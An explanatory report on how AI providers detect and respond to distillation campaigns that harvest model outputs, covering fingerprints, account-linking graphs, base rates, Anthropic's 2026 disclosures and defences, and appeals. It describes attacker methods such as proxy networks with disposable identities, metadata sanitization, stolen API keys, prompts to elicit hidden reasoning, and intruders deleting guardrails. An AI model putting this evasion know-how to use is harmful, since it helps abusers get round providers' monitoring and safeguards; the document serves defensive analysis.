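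A client fingerprint is a short code that a service computes from technical details of how a program connects, such as the encryption options it offers. In *Responsible use of AI in App & API Protector and related solutions*, Akamai, which filters web traffic, lists request headers and fingerprints of two connection protocols among the data it gathers. Changing a fingerprint usually takes more effort than editing the user agent. But a fingerprint identifies a program, so everyone who runs the same version of a popular library may share one.

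In the campaign that GreyNoise attributes to researchers or bug bounty hunters, its decoy servers recorded attacks from 62 addresses in 27 countries, but 99% of the attacks shared one fingerprint. The fingerprint suggests that these attacks came from one tool, although a count of addresses would suggest dozens of attackers. GreyNoise thinks the tool was probably Nuclei, an open-source scanner that anyone can download, so the fingerprint can't establish that one person was behind the campaign.

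| Signal | What it identifies | Who may honestly share it |
|---|---|---|
| Source address | A network connection | Students at a university, a company's staff |
| Client fingerprint | A program and its version | Everyone who uses the same library |
| Account age | Nobody; it is the time since sign-up | Everyone who joined after a product launch |
| Sign-up route | The channel, such as a startup scheme or a cloud platform | Everyone else in the scheme |
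| Payment method | Whoever pays | A family, the departments of a company |
| Change to logging or filters | The login that made the change | Engineers who share an administrator's login |

Several of these signals can occur together for innocent reasons. ShieldLabs, which sells device-recognition software, notes that a family plan, a shared team login and a resold credential can all appear as one account on many devices.

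Checks on an account's history can also miss a stolen key. In one extortion case, according to Anthropic, the attacker used a victim's stolen AI key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. The account's age, sign-up route and payment method presumably all belonged to an honest company, so checking them would have found nothing wrong. A new address or fingerprint might have revealed the theft, although these also change when a company moves its software to another cloud.

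Sign-up records are most useful before an account has any history. *Inside the underground market for AI access*, by the login-management company Okta, describes over 105,000 attempts to sign up for an AI video service's free trials in one month, from 251 IP addresses. That is about 418 attempts per address, or 14 a day. The attackers also used disposable email addresses. Students sharing a university's IP address might make as many attempts in the first week of term, but they would have little reason to use disposable email.

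The sign-up route can also suggest a motive. Google offers AI startups up to $350,000 in credits, and Anthropic offers up to $100,000. Okta reports that fraudsters use bots to register fake accounts, pool the credits and sell access to them. Anthropic named startup, education and security-research programmes as the routes that fraudsters exploited most. Most people who use these programmes are probably honest, so the route justifies a closer check at sign-up but is a poor reason for a ban.

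### Changes to logs and filters

An intruder in a company's cloud account may change the account's settings before using its models. Elastic's rule for deleted or weakened Bedrock guardrails raises an alert when someone successfully deletes or updates a guardrail, or deletes or replaces the guardrail configuration that an organization enforces across its accounts. The rule uses the audit log, so it works even if the customer never turned on the optional log of prompts.

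Despite its title, the rule doesn't check whether an update weakened a filter, so an engineer who tightens one sets off the same alert as an intruder who loosens it. Elastic expects false alarms from teams that tune their filters and suggests exempting the logins they use. But an intruder who steals an exempted login can delete the filters without an alert. Checking each change against the team's list of approved changes, which Elastic also recommends, takes longer but avoids this gap.

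The four operations don't include switching off the optional log. Most of Elastic's other Bedrock rules need that log, so a customer that relies on them should have a separate alert for when it is switched off. Such changes are rare enough in most companies that someone can review every one.

### The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026

Extraction campaigns can involve thousands of accounts. Anthropic reported the best-documented examples on 23 February 2026, when it accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges to copy Claude's abilities.

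| | DeepSeek | Moonshot | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges | Over 150,000 | Over 3.4 million | Over 13 million |
| Abilities sought | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision | Coding as an agent, tool use |
| Signals | Synchronized traffic, identical patterns, shared payment methods | Hundreds of accounts of different types, through several access routes | Rapid switch to a new model |
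| Basis for naming the company | Request metadata led to particular researchers | Request metadata matched senior employees' public profiles | Request metadata and infrastructure; timing matched the company's public product plans |

DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest. Some of its prompts asked Claude to imagine and write out the step-by-step reasoning behind a finished answer, which produces training text on how to reach an answer. Others had Claude grade answers against criteria so that another model could learn from the grades. Anthropic interpreted the synchronized traffic across accounts as load balancing, in which a program spreads work over many accounts to get more done, keep going if one account fails, and avoid detection. An honest company might spread its work over several API keys for either of the first two reasons, but it would be less likely to use accounts in false names.

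Anthropic published a data-analyst prompt that approximates those it saw. It begins "You are an expert data analyst combining statistical rigor with deep domain knowledge" and asks for insights based on real data, with complete and transparent reasoning. Hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow ability. If 300 accounts sent 30,000 variations, each would have sent only 100 on average.

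Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. During the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours. A fast switch alone is weak evidence of common control, since honest customers also switch quickly. The evidence is stronger when accounts that already share a template all change models at the same time.

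Linking accounts to each other doesn't show which company runs them. Anthropic named the companies with "high confidence", based on network addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from partners who had seen the same activity. Metadata that leads to particular researchers is strong evidence if it is genuine. A match with MiniMax's product plans is weaker evidence, because many companies were working on coding agents.

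Anthropic's post includes no account records or addresses, so outsiders can't reproduce the attribution. It has some support from OpenAI, a competitor, which had also accused China-based firms, including these three, of large-scale distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The US agencies' advisory names all three as well, but it includes MiniMax's 24-hour switch, so it probably draws partly on Anthropic's findings.

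Some of the advisory's details also call for caution. NSA, CISA and FBI list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025. SecureWorld points out that the agencies offer no direct evidence for their statement that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns.

According to eSecurity Planet, China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the advisory by arguing that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique. Johnson (2026), in *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, agrees that AI companies commonly distil other systems in legitimate work. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that researchers thought a later American claim, that Moonshot had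 built its Kimi K3 model by distillation, lacked evidence. That criticism doesn't address the February campaigns, but evidence is a difficulty there too, because the public has to take much of Anthropic's specific and plausible account on trust.

### Why limits on single accounts miss campaigns

The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each (16 million exchanges ÷ 24,000 accounts). Anthropic doesn't report how long they were active, but over 30 days that would be about 22 exchanges a day, slightly fewer than each of the harvester's accounts sends.

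The average varied widely between campaigns. If Moonshot's "hundreds" of accounts means fewer than 1,000, then each sent more than 3,400 exchanges on average, while accounts in the other two campaigns averaged under 600. The accounts may also have carried other traffic. Anthropic found one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed extraction with unrelated customers' requests. Such mixing makes window tests of content less sensitive.

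Anthropic's report from September 2026 gives enough figures to work out daily rates for four later operations:

| Operation | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's relay of its customers' requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 | 13 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai), one pipeline | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | 282 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 | About 860 |

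The Zhipu figure assumes that its 273 accounts carried all of the pipeline's traffic. The rates differ more than a hundredfold, but all are well below the benchmark company's 2,000 prompts a night. A limit of 1,000 requests a day would stop the benchmark company halfway through its test but would not affect the average account in any of the four operations.

A stricter limit would help only if accounts were hard to open, because

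campaign's daily maximum = limit per account × number of accounts

If each account were limited to 100 exchanges a day, Alibaba would have needed 30,000 accounts to reach its peak, only 50% more than the largest proxy network in Anthropic's February disclosure had. Banning accounts one at a time has the same weakness, because the proxy services replace them. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to another pool. From May to July, Alibaba had over 151 million exchanges, more than nine times the combined total of the three February campaigns.

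### Linking accounts as a graph

To measure or stop a campaign, a provider has to find the accounts used in it. It can build a graph that links any two accounts sharing an attribute, such as a payment card. A group of linked accounts may have a single operator.

A rare attribute should count for more than a common one, because unrelated accounts seldom share it by chance. One simple measure is

strength of a link = all accounts ÷ accounts with the attribute

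If an operator's accounts always share the attribute, this is roughly how many times likelier a match is between two of that operator's accounts than between two unrelated ones. For a provider with 100,000 accounts:

| Shared attribute | Accounts that have it | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud region | 20,000 | 5 |
| Fingerprint of a popular library | 10,000 | 10 |
| Startup scheme | 2,000 | 50 |
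| Payment card | 4 | 25,000 |

Suppose the odds that two accounts have the same operator are 1 to 10,000 before the analyst looks at any attribute. The analyst then multiplies these odds by the strength of the link. If the accounts share a cloud region, a link of strength 5, the odds become 5 to 10,000, a probability of 0.05%. If they instead share a payment card, a link of strength 25,000, the odds become 25,000 to 10,000, a probability of about 71%.

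The difference is just as large across the whole graph. Linking every pair of accounts in the same region would create about 200 million links and put a fifth of the customers into one group, while linking the accounts that share the payment card creates only six links among four accounts.

Several common attributes together can be stronger evidence of a link than any one alone. If two accounts share the region, the library and the startup scheme, multiplying the strengths of these attributes gives 5 × 10 × 50 = 2,500, a tenth of the strength of the card. This is valid only if the attributes are independent. Startups may well favour the same library and region, in which case the true strength would be lower than 2,500.

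A false link between two accounts can also connect one of them to every account linked to the other. If accounts A and B share a card, and B and C share a residential IP address, the graph puts all three in one group. If the second match is a coincidence, the provider will wrongly apply its conclusions about A to C. In a large group connected by such chains, the analyst should check that each account has more than one independent link to the others.

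A well-organized campaign may leave few rare attributes to match. The first pool of accounts that Alibaba used had residential proxies, disposable email addresses and virtual cards (card numbers that a bank or app issues on request), which can give each account its own IP address, email and card. Shared behaviour, such as a prompt template or matching timing, may then be the only strong link left. An analyst can also match accounts that paid with virtual cards, but this is a weaker link because many careful shoppers use them too.

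Accounts can be linked correctly and still be attributed to the wrong organization. Some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so their common operator was the proxy service. Another group in Anthropic's report ran fake dating apps, mostly through accounts tied to proxy networks based in China, so not all traffic from a proxy network is necessarily extraction.

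### A university, a corporate gateway and a lawful reseller

A university might have 3,000 of a provider's 100,000 accounts. Its students share a network address and an email domain, each of which gives a link of strength 33. Multiplying the two strengths gives more than 1,000, but both links reflect the same fact, that the students attend one university. Their homework may also make their prompts similar.

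A small college with 40 accounts behind one address would look worse. The link would have a strength of 2,500, because rarity among all customers doesn't show how many people share an attribute. The provider has to recognise that the address belongs to a college and discount it. Different payment cards then suggest different people, although a fraudster with an education account can hide among them.

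A corporate gateway sends all of a company's traffic out through one address. Some gateways also decrypt traffic to inspect it and open a new connection to the provider, which gives every program behind them the gateway's own fingerprint. If the company also pays for 300 accounts with one card, the accounts match on almost every attribute. Linking them in the graph is correct, since one company controls them all, but the link itself is not a sign of abuse. It makes more sense to merge the accounts into one customer and compare their total use with that customer's contract and past use.

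A reseller that has the provider's permission to sell access is harder to judge. If it opens a separate account for each of 5,000 customers and pays for them all with one card, the accounts look like a fraudulent proxy network. If it sends everyone through one account, the provider sees a single large customer, and a harvester among the 5,000 is almost impossible to detect with any test based on identity.

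Lawful and unlawful resellers may produce the same telemetry. A lawful reseller has a contract under its real name and can identify which customer sent a suspicious request. Anthropic now requires some accounts that show signs of unauthorized resale to verify their identity, and bans those that don't. This should distinguish lawful from unlawful resellers in many cases, but it doesn't help when the reseller is a registered company with a hidden owner. Anthropic found that MiniMax had set up a proxy service through a shell company with no obvious link to MiniMax. The service offered Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but none of MiniMax's own.

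### What resellers and aggregators remove from the record

An aggregator offers many companies' models through a single interface. When a customer sends it a question, the aggregator's server makes a new request to the model's provider, so the provider records that server's address and software and the aggregator's account. If a proxy uses a stolen key, the provider records the key owner's account instead. The customer's own address, fingerprint and payment card reach the provider only if the intermediary passes them on.

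Forwarding normally causes some of this loss, and some is deliberate. The agencies' advisory describes aggregators that automatically obscure information about users, and a grey market of proxies that make requests harder to trace. The accused companies also remove identifying details before requests leave their own systems. The advisory calls this "automated request metadata sanitization", as quoted in Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*. According to SecureWorld, the companies use a central routing system to manage their requests to different models and providers.

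Routing usually preserves the text of the prompt, the model requested and the time of arrival, and it also leaves some traces of its own. The agencies report that the companies' systems switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. A provider that bans a group of accounts can therefore watch for other accounts that take up the same template and volume soon afterwards. An honest customer whose reseller has just lost its accounts would also switch, so this too is evidence of a common source but not of its purpose.

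Providers can't use account linking to find a company that never contacts them. Anthropic says SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude. Those people may have been ordinary users, and the copying began only after the answers had left the service. Tom's Hardware reports that proxy operators collect every prompt and response that passes through their servers, including, for coding agents, the contents of the user's software project.

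A reseller's claimed sales are also a poor guide to how many requests a particular provider should look for, because the reseller may be sending customers' requests to other models. Researchers at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center audited 17 proxy services and found that many substituted other models for the ones they advertised. One service's "Gemini-2.5" scored 37% on a medical test, compared with nearly 84% for Google's official version.

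### Sharing indicators between companies

An indicator is a detail that may help others recognise the same activity, such as a network address or a fingerprint. If a harvester opens one account with each of five providers and pays for them all with the same card, each provider sees a card with one account, which is normal. The providers have to compare records to discover that the card links five accounts.

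Anthropic describes campaigns that were split across several companies' models. Zhipu sent security puzzles to another American company's best model and used Claude mainly to grade the answers. Anthropic therefore had records of the grading, while the other company presumably had records of the answers. The dating-app operation also used several companies' models for different tasks, and Anthropic shared its findings with the other laboratories. OpenAI has likewise disabled accounts linked to Chinese government-affiliated hackers and shared indicators with industry partners.

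The US agencies want this sharing to be routine between model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the White House plans to share information about distillation with AI companies and help them coordinate. SecureWorld notes that competing laboratories have no established system for sharing at this level, and that the advisory doesn't specify who would run one or how the law would protect participants. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubts that the American plan will worry China's laboratories much.

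Sharing also puts people who have done nothing wrong at risk. A list of suspicious IP addresses could include those of people whose routers are infected, and a student could lose access to several services because somebody else at the university abused one. The damage grows if companies treat an indicator as proof of abuse, because they then repeat one provider's false positive. An expiry date on each address would limit this, since the addresses of home connections and rented servers are reassigned to new users.

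Prompt text is even more sensitive. The requests that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot sent to Claude included conversations with their own users, and Anthropic found names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people in these requests. Many of those people had used a model-routing service and probably didn't know that Anthropic would receive their words. If Anthropic shared the prompts as evidence of extraction, it would pass the same private data to more companies.

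Companies can share less by exchanging hashes, which are codes computed from account details such as IP addresses, and looking for matches. Hashing protects some details less well than others. For example, there are only about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, the older and still common type, so anyone can hash all of them in less than a day and find the address behind each shared hash. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents outsiders from doing this, but any company that holds the key still can.

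## From signals to a decision about an account

A shared payment card or a matching hash can give a provider reason to look at an account. The provider then has to decide whether to leave the account alone, restrict it or close it. Most signals that suggest abuse also occur on honest accounts, and honest accounts vastly outnumber abusive ones, so even a good detector can flag more honest accounts than abusive ones.

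### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a provider checks 1,000,000 windows of traffic, 100 of which contain an attack. Its detector catches every attack and flags 0.3% of benign windows, the rate Liu and colleagues measured for their detector. The 999,900 benign windows produce about 3,000 false alarms, so the precision is 100 ÷ 3,100, or about 3%. An analyst would investigate about 30 benign windows for every attack.

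In general,

precision = b × t ÷ (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of windows that contain an attack (the base rate), t is the true positive rate and f is the false positive rate. For the same detector, precision depends heavily on b:

| Share of windows with an attack | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 97.4% |
| 1% | 77.1% |
| 0.1% | 25.0% |
| 0.01% | 3.2% |

Researchers often test detectors on equal numbers of attacks and honest cases, as in the first row. *SITO* (2026), which evaluates a commercial service that checks text for harm, warns that precision on such a set overstates precision in use. It therefore recalculates precision for traffic in which 1%, 5% or 10% of messages are harmful. Even 1% is 100 times the share of attacks in the example above.

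Computer security has long faced this problem. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate is what limits an intrusion detector's performance. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found only slight improvement since then, with most false alarm rates still around 1% and only a few near 0.1%. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious computer commands that produced far more false alarms in use than its developers had expected. They traced the excess to the base rate and warned that tuning the detector to reduce false alarms could make it miss more attacks.

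For half the alarms in the example to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be 30 times lower, at 0.01%. Confirming such a low rate would also be hard, because a tester would need about 30,000 independent windows of honest traffic without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.01%.

As with filter triggers, busy customers get a disproportionate number of false alarms. *Let Them Steal* (2026), which tests a trap for extraction attacks, makes a similar point about error rates per query. Its tests therefore included several kinds of heavy user as well as 500 simulated honest sessions of 50 medical questions each. No heavy user set off the trap at a suspicion threshold of 0.6. But the 95th percentile score for one kind, a student asking rapid questions before an exam, was 0.57, just below the threshold, and real students may behave differently.

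### Combining signals

Since one alarm is rarely enough, an analyst has to combine several. The likelihood ratio measures how much a signal should count:

strength = share of abusive accounts that show the signal ÷ share of honest accounts that show it

A strength of 1 means that the signal carries no information. When Liu and colleagues applied SEAT's original procedure to prompts, it flagged 15.0% of attacking users and 14.3% of honest ones, a strength of 1.05. Another older method, CAP, flagged 21.4% of attacks and 1.9% of honest cases, a strength of about 11. CAP's alarms were therefore useful, even though it missed almost four attacks in five.

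As with links between accounts, the analyst multiplies the starting odds by the strength of each signal, provided the signals are independent among both abusive and honest accounts. Odds convert to a probability by dividing them by one plus themselves. Suppose one account is abusive for every 10,000 honest ones, and an account shows three independent signals:

| Evidence so far | Odds of abuse | Probability |
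|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% |
| A signal of strength 20 | 20 to 10,000 | 0.2% |
| Another of strength 30 | 600 to 10,000 | 6% |
| A third of strength 50 | 30,000 to 10,000 | 75% |

After two fairly strong signals, the account is still about 94% likely to be honest.

The starting odds matter as much as the signals. If about one account in 1,000 were abusive, the first two signals would give a probability of about 38% rather than 6%. No provider knows the exact share of abusive accounts, because it includes abuse that nobody has found.

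A check that finds nothing lowers the probability of abuse, so an analyst who records only the alarms will overestimate it. Suppose 50% of abusive accounts and 1% of honest ones show the third signal. If the signal is absent, the analyst should multiply the odds by 50 ÷ 99, or about 0.5, which lowers the probability from 6% to 3%.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Request and token counts are not independent, because every request that reaches the model uses tokens. Suppose 2% of honest accounts and 40% of abusive accounts exceed a limit on requests, and the same percentages exceed a limit on tokens. Each signal then has a strength of 20 (40% divided by 2%). Multiplying the two strengths gives 400, but this is justified only if the signals are independent.

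Heavy customers tend to score high on both counts, so the two are not independent. If they were, only 40 of 100,000 honest accounts would exceed both limits. Suppose instead that 1,800 (1.8%) do, along with 38% of abusive accounts. The combined strength is 38 ÷ 1.8, or about 21, so the second count has added almost nothing to the first.

The mistake can change the decision. Combined with the signal of strength 50, the wrong figure of 400 gives a 67% probability of abuse, while the correct figure gives about 10%. The analyst can avoid this mistake by counting the honest and abusive accounts that exceed both limits and treating the result as a single signal.

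Signals from different records can also overlap. The benchmark company sends many requests, at regular times, from one template and on a narrow range of subjects, all because it runs a scheduled test. It makes more sense to compare the company with other customers who run tests, many of whom will show the same four signals.

A provider can also train a model to weigh the signals together. *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (2026) combined data covering different timescales and found that this far outperformed rule-based approaches. Such a model can learn that two counts overlap, but it usually needs examples of known abuse. If the provider has caught only careless attackers, the model will mostly learn to recognise attackers like them.

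### What waiting costs

An analyst can often become more certain by waiting, but an attacker uses the time to collect more answers. Suppose the harvester's accounts, taken together, give the provider a new independent signal of strength 3 each day. If the odds of abuse start at 1 to 10,000, the probability is about 7% after six days and 86% after ten. In those four extra days, the harvester collects another 100,000 answers.

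The calculation works only if each day brings new evidence. The benchmark company repeats the same test every night, so the analyst learns hardly anything from the tenth night that they didn't learn from the first. Multiplying by 3 each time would eventually make any regular customer look guilty.

In computer networks, acting on every alarm wastes resources when attackers are rare, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes this dilemma and proposes policies based on waiting times as a compromise.

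How long to wait depends on what the provider plans to do. Let L be the loss from leaving an attacker alone until more evidence arrives, and H the harm that a response does to an honest customer. Acting now is better if the probability of abuse exceeds

H ÷ (H + L)

Suppose the provider would lose $1,000 by waiting another day, and that each of these responses would prevent the whole loss:

| Response for one day | Harm to an honest customer | Act if the probability exceeds |
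|---|---|---|
| Withhold the model's reasoning | $10 | 1% |
| Lower the rate limit | $100 | 9% |
| Suspend the account | $10,000 | 91% |

If the probability of abuse is 6%, the provider should withhold reasoning but leave the rate limit unchanged. At 75%, it should lower the rate limit but not suspend the account. If lowering the limit prevented only half the loss, the threshold for doing so would rise from 9% to about 17%.

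These amounts are invented, and a real provider would struggle to put a price on extraction. The loss may also vary from day to day. If the copy learns most of what it can from the first few hundred answers, acting on the second day may be too late.

### Anthropic's defences of October 2026

Anthropic has published the most detailed results from using such defences. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), posted on 12 October, cites "early evidence" that new methods had reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes three layers of defence.

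Anthropic restricts access to Claude's reasoning, the text that Claude writes before its answer. For Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, API accounts created after 31 August 2026 can't edit the model's record of a conversation, which blocks one way of getting the protected reasoning. Older models can't read the reasoning of newer ones, and only the organization that made a request to Claude Sonnet 5.5 can use the reasoning produced for that request.

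The second layer is a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to make Claude reveal its reasoning. Anthropic says the classifier's false positive rate is below 0.1%. If that rate is per request, a provider that answers 5 million honest requests a day could wrongly block up to 5,000 of them.

The third layer penalizes repeated attempts with stricter usage limits. It also includes Anthropic's charges for blocked requests, which took effect on 24 September and apply only to safeguards with a false positive rate below 0.1%. The charge for one mistake is small, but an honest customer whose template keeps triggering the classifier will pay for answers it never receives.

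Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some within two hours of the start of an attack. On their busiest day, Alibaba's accounts averaged about 70 requests each every two hours. But the fastest bans don't show how long a typical ban took, and the proxy networks behind the February campaigns replaced banned accounts with new ones.

The defences forced some developers to update their software, and Anthropic gave up what it called meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic. According to 许, Anthropic acknowledged that providers often have an incentive to do nothing, since distillers are paying customers. The lost revenue is therefore some evidence that the company took the problem seriously, though it doesn't show that the defences worked.

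### Detection or restriction?

The 90–99% figure seems to refer only to the reasoning a distiller collects. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Anthropic as saying that the number of reasoning tokens extracted was "10 to 100 times lower" than before, and attributes the fall to safeguards that restrict access to reasoning. A distiller could lose 95% of the reasoning and still collect as many final answers as before.

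Reasoning is valuable to a distiller, but it isn't the only useful part of an exchange. In Anthropic's tests, a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. A model trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%, which is 8.6 percentage points lower. Measuring how much a model still learns from the summaries would also require its score before any of this training. *The Distillation Game* (2026) argues that limiting explicit reasoning doesn't solve the underlying problem, because a distiller can also use other parts of the output.

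Detection and restriction both affect the total:

reasoning collected = exchanges × reasoning tokens per exchange

The total amount of reasoning falls by 95% if bans halve the number of exchanges and restrictions cut the reasoning in each by 90%, but also if bans achieve nothing and restrictions cut the reasoning in each by 95%. The overall figure is poor evidence of how well Anthropic can recognise an abusive account, because a rule that applies to every new account works even if the provider can't tell a harvester from an honest customer.

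The measures started at different times, which could help separate their effects. Anthropic could compare extraction through accounts created just before and just after 31 August, since the ban on editing conversations covers only the later ones. But distillers who knew about the rule would prefer older accounts. This would shift extraction from new accounts to old ones and make the restriction look more effective than it was.

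### Measuring extraction that nobody noticed

A provider can count only the extraction it recognises. Suppose distillers collect 120 million reasoning tokens a day and the provider recognises 100 million of them. After it introduces new defences, it recognises only 5 million a day, an apparent fall of 95%. If distillers are also collecting 45 million a day by a method the provider doesn't recognise, the true total has fallen by only 58%, from 120 million to 50 million.

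Restrictions reduce this uncertainty somewhat, because they also limit what unnoticed distillers can collect. A provider has several imperfect ways to estimate how much distillation it still misses.

A provider can review a random sample of accounts that no detector has flagged. If it reviews 1,000 and finds no abuse, it can be 95% confident that less than about 0.3% of unflagged accounts are abusive. If there are 100,000 such accounts, about 300 could still be abusive. Reviewers may also fail to recognise abuse in the accounts they examine.

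A second option is to estimate the number of missed accounts by comparing two detectors, as ecologists estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping. Suppose one detector finds 80 abusive accounts, another finds 50, and 40 accounts appear on both lists. The second detector has found half of the first one's accounts. If it has also found half of all abusive accounts, there are 100 in total. The two lists together contain 90, so the provider has missed about 10. This estimate is too low if both detectors tend to find the same careless attackers and miss the same careful ones.

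Staff can also run simulated campaigns without telling the analysts and measure how many the analysts catch. This gives a true positive rate, but only for attacks the staff thought of.

Evidence from outside the service is harder to get but doesn't depend on telemetry. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) mentions statistical watermarks, which are patterns in a model's answers that can later help identify another model trained on those answers. If a rival's model carried the watermark, the provider would know that it had missed something, though not necessarily which accounts were responsible.

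### An accusation in November 2026

False positives are as hard to count as missed attacks. On 24 November 2026, an anonymous user of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, asked how a company could prove that it was not distilling Anthropic's models. According to KIberblick's *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (2026), the user wrote that Anthropic had accused their firm of collecting Claude's answers to train its own model, and had given it 24 hours to show otherwise. The user said the firm trained no models, and suspected that the accusation was prompted by its automated regression benchmarks, which were tests that ran whenever it changed its AI settings.

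Nobody has verified the story. The user did not publish Anthropic's message or return to the discussion, and Anthropic had not commented publicly by 26 November. The suspected cause is at least plausible. KIberblick notes that a regression test doesn't break Anthropic's rules but can look like distillation, because a program sends many similar requests and stores the answers.

Several commenters suspected a leaked key instead, in which case the firm was being blamed for a thief's requests. Records could help to tell the explanations apart:

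| Explanation | What the records would probably show |
|---|---|
| Regression tests | Repeated prompts, from the firm's usual addresses, soon after changes to its settings |
| A leaked key | Addresses, software or prompts that the firm doesn't recognise |
| Distillation by the firm | Mostly new prompts, chosen to cover an ability |

The firm can't prove that it never trained a model on the answers, but it can show that its traffic has another explanation. If its code history shows a change to the settings shortly before each burst of requests, that is strong evidence that the firm was testing those changes. KIberblick recommends keeping such a history, logging what each process uses the model for, and using separate keys for production, tests and benchmarks. Separate keys would also let the provider suspend the test key without shutting down the firm's product.

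A customer's public complaint of being wrongly accused, even if true, is consistent with a low false positive rate. A provider that wrongly accused only 0.1% of 100,000 honest accounts would accuse 100. Wrongly accused customers have more reason to post than customers with no problem, so one complaint doesn't show that the rate is high. A distiller could also post the same complaint.

### Appeals

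An appeal is most useful when it brings in evidence the detector didn't have, such as the customer's code history, contract or list of office addresses. A reviewer who looks only at the same request counts and template will probably repeat the detector's mistake.

The provider can limit its losses while it waits for that evidence. If it cut the harvester's allowance by 90%, the harvester would collect 25,000 answers during a ten-day review, the same number as in one day at full speed. An honest firm might manage for ten days with a reduced allowance, particularly if the provider restricted only the key that triggered the alarm. The firm would have more trouble assembling its records within 24 hours, especially over a weekend. Asking the customer for an explanation would alert an attacker, so the provider has to reduce the allowance before it asks.

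Successful appeals give only a minimum for the number of mistaken bans. Suppose a provider bans 1,000 accounts, 100 customers appeal, and the provider correctly reinstates 40. At least 4% of the bans were wrong. The 900 customers who didn't appeal may have been abusive, or they may have found it easier to switch to a competitor than to appeal.

Even a small error rate can affect many accounts when a provider bans them in large numbers. Anthropic (2026) reported in its Transparency Hub that it had banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, for all kinds of violation. If 1% of those bans had been mistakes, 14,500 accounts would have been wrongly banned.

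### Attackers who adapt

Laboratory tests usually hold the attacker's behaviour fixed, but real attackers adapt to defences. Libon and colleagues examined antidistillation sampling, a defence that alters a model's answers so that another model learns less from them. Under the original test's assumptions, the defence reduced the copied model's accuracy by about 40%. When they changed only the number of queries the attacker could make, the reduction could shrink to a few percent.

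They recommend that anyone reporting on a defence state three assumptions about the attacker: how many queries it can send, how many different prompts it has, and which API features it can use. They also warn that testing a defence against a weak attacker can create a false sense of security. *DistillGuard* (2026), a comparison of several defences, considers only a naive attacker and describes its results as upper bounds on protection. *The Distillation Game* also argues for testing defences against attackers who choose the best response to them.

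All three studies concern defences that alter or limit a model's answers, but detectors have the same weakness. Liu and colleagues describe their tests of adaptive attackers as representative, not exhaustive. They tested only the text of prompts, and note that a real service could also use timing, account details and evidence from several windows. An attacker would then have more to disguise, though each addition could also cause new false alarms.

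Adaptation also makes old signal strengths misleading. Suppose the signal of strength 50 appeared on 50% of abusive accounts and 1% of honest ones. If attackers learn to avoid it and only 5% of abusive accounts still show it, its strength falls to 5. An account with all three signals in the earlier table now has a 23% probability of being abusive, but an analyst using the old strength would calculate 75%. The provider can use ordinary traffic to update the share of honest accounts that show the signal every week, but it can update the share for abusive accounts only when it catches or simulates new attacks.
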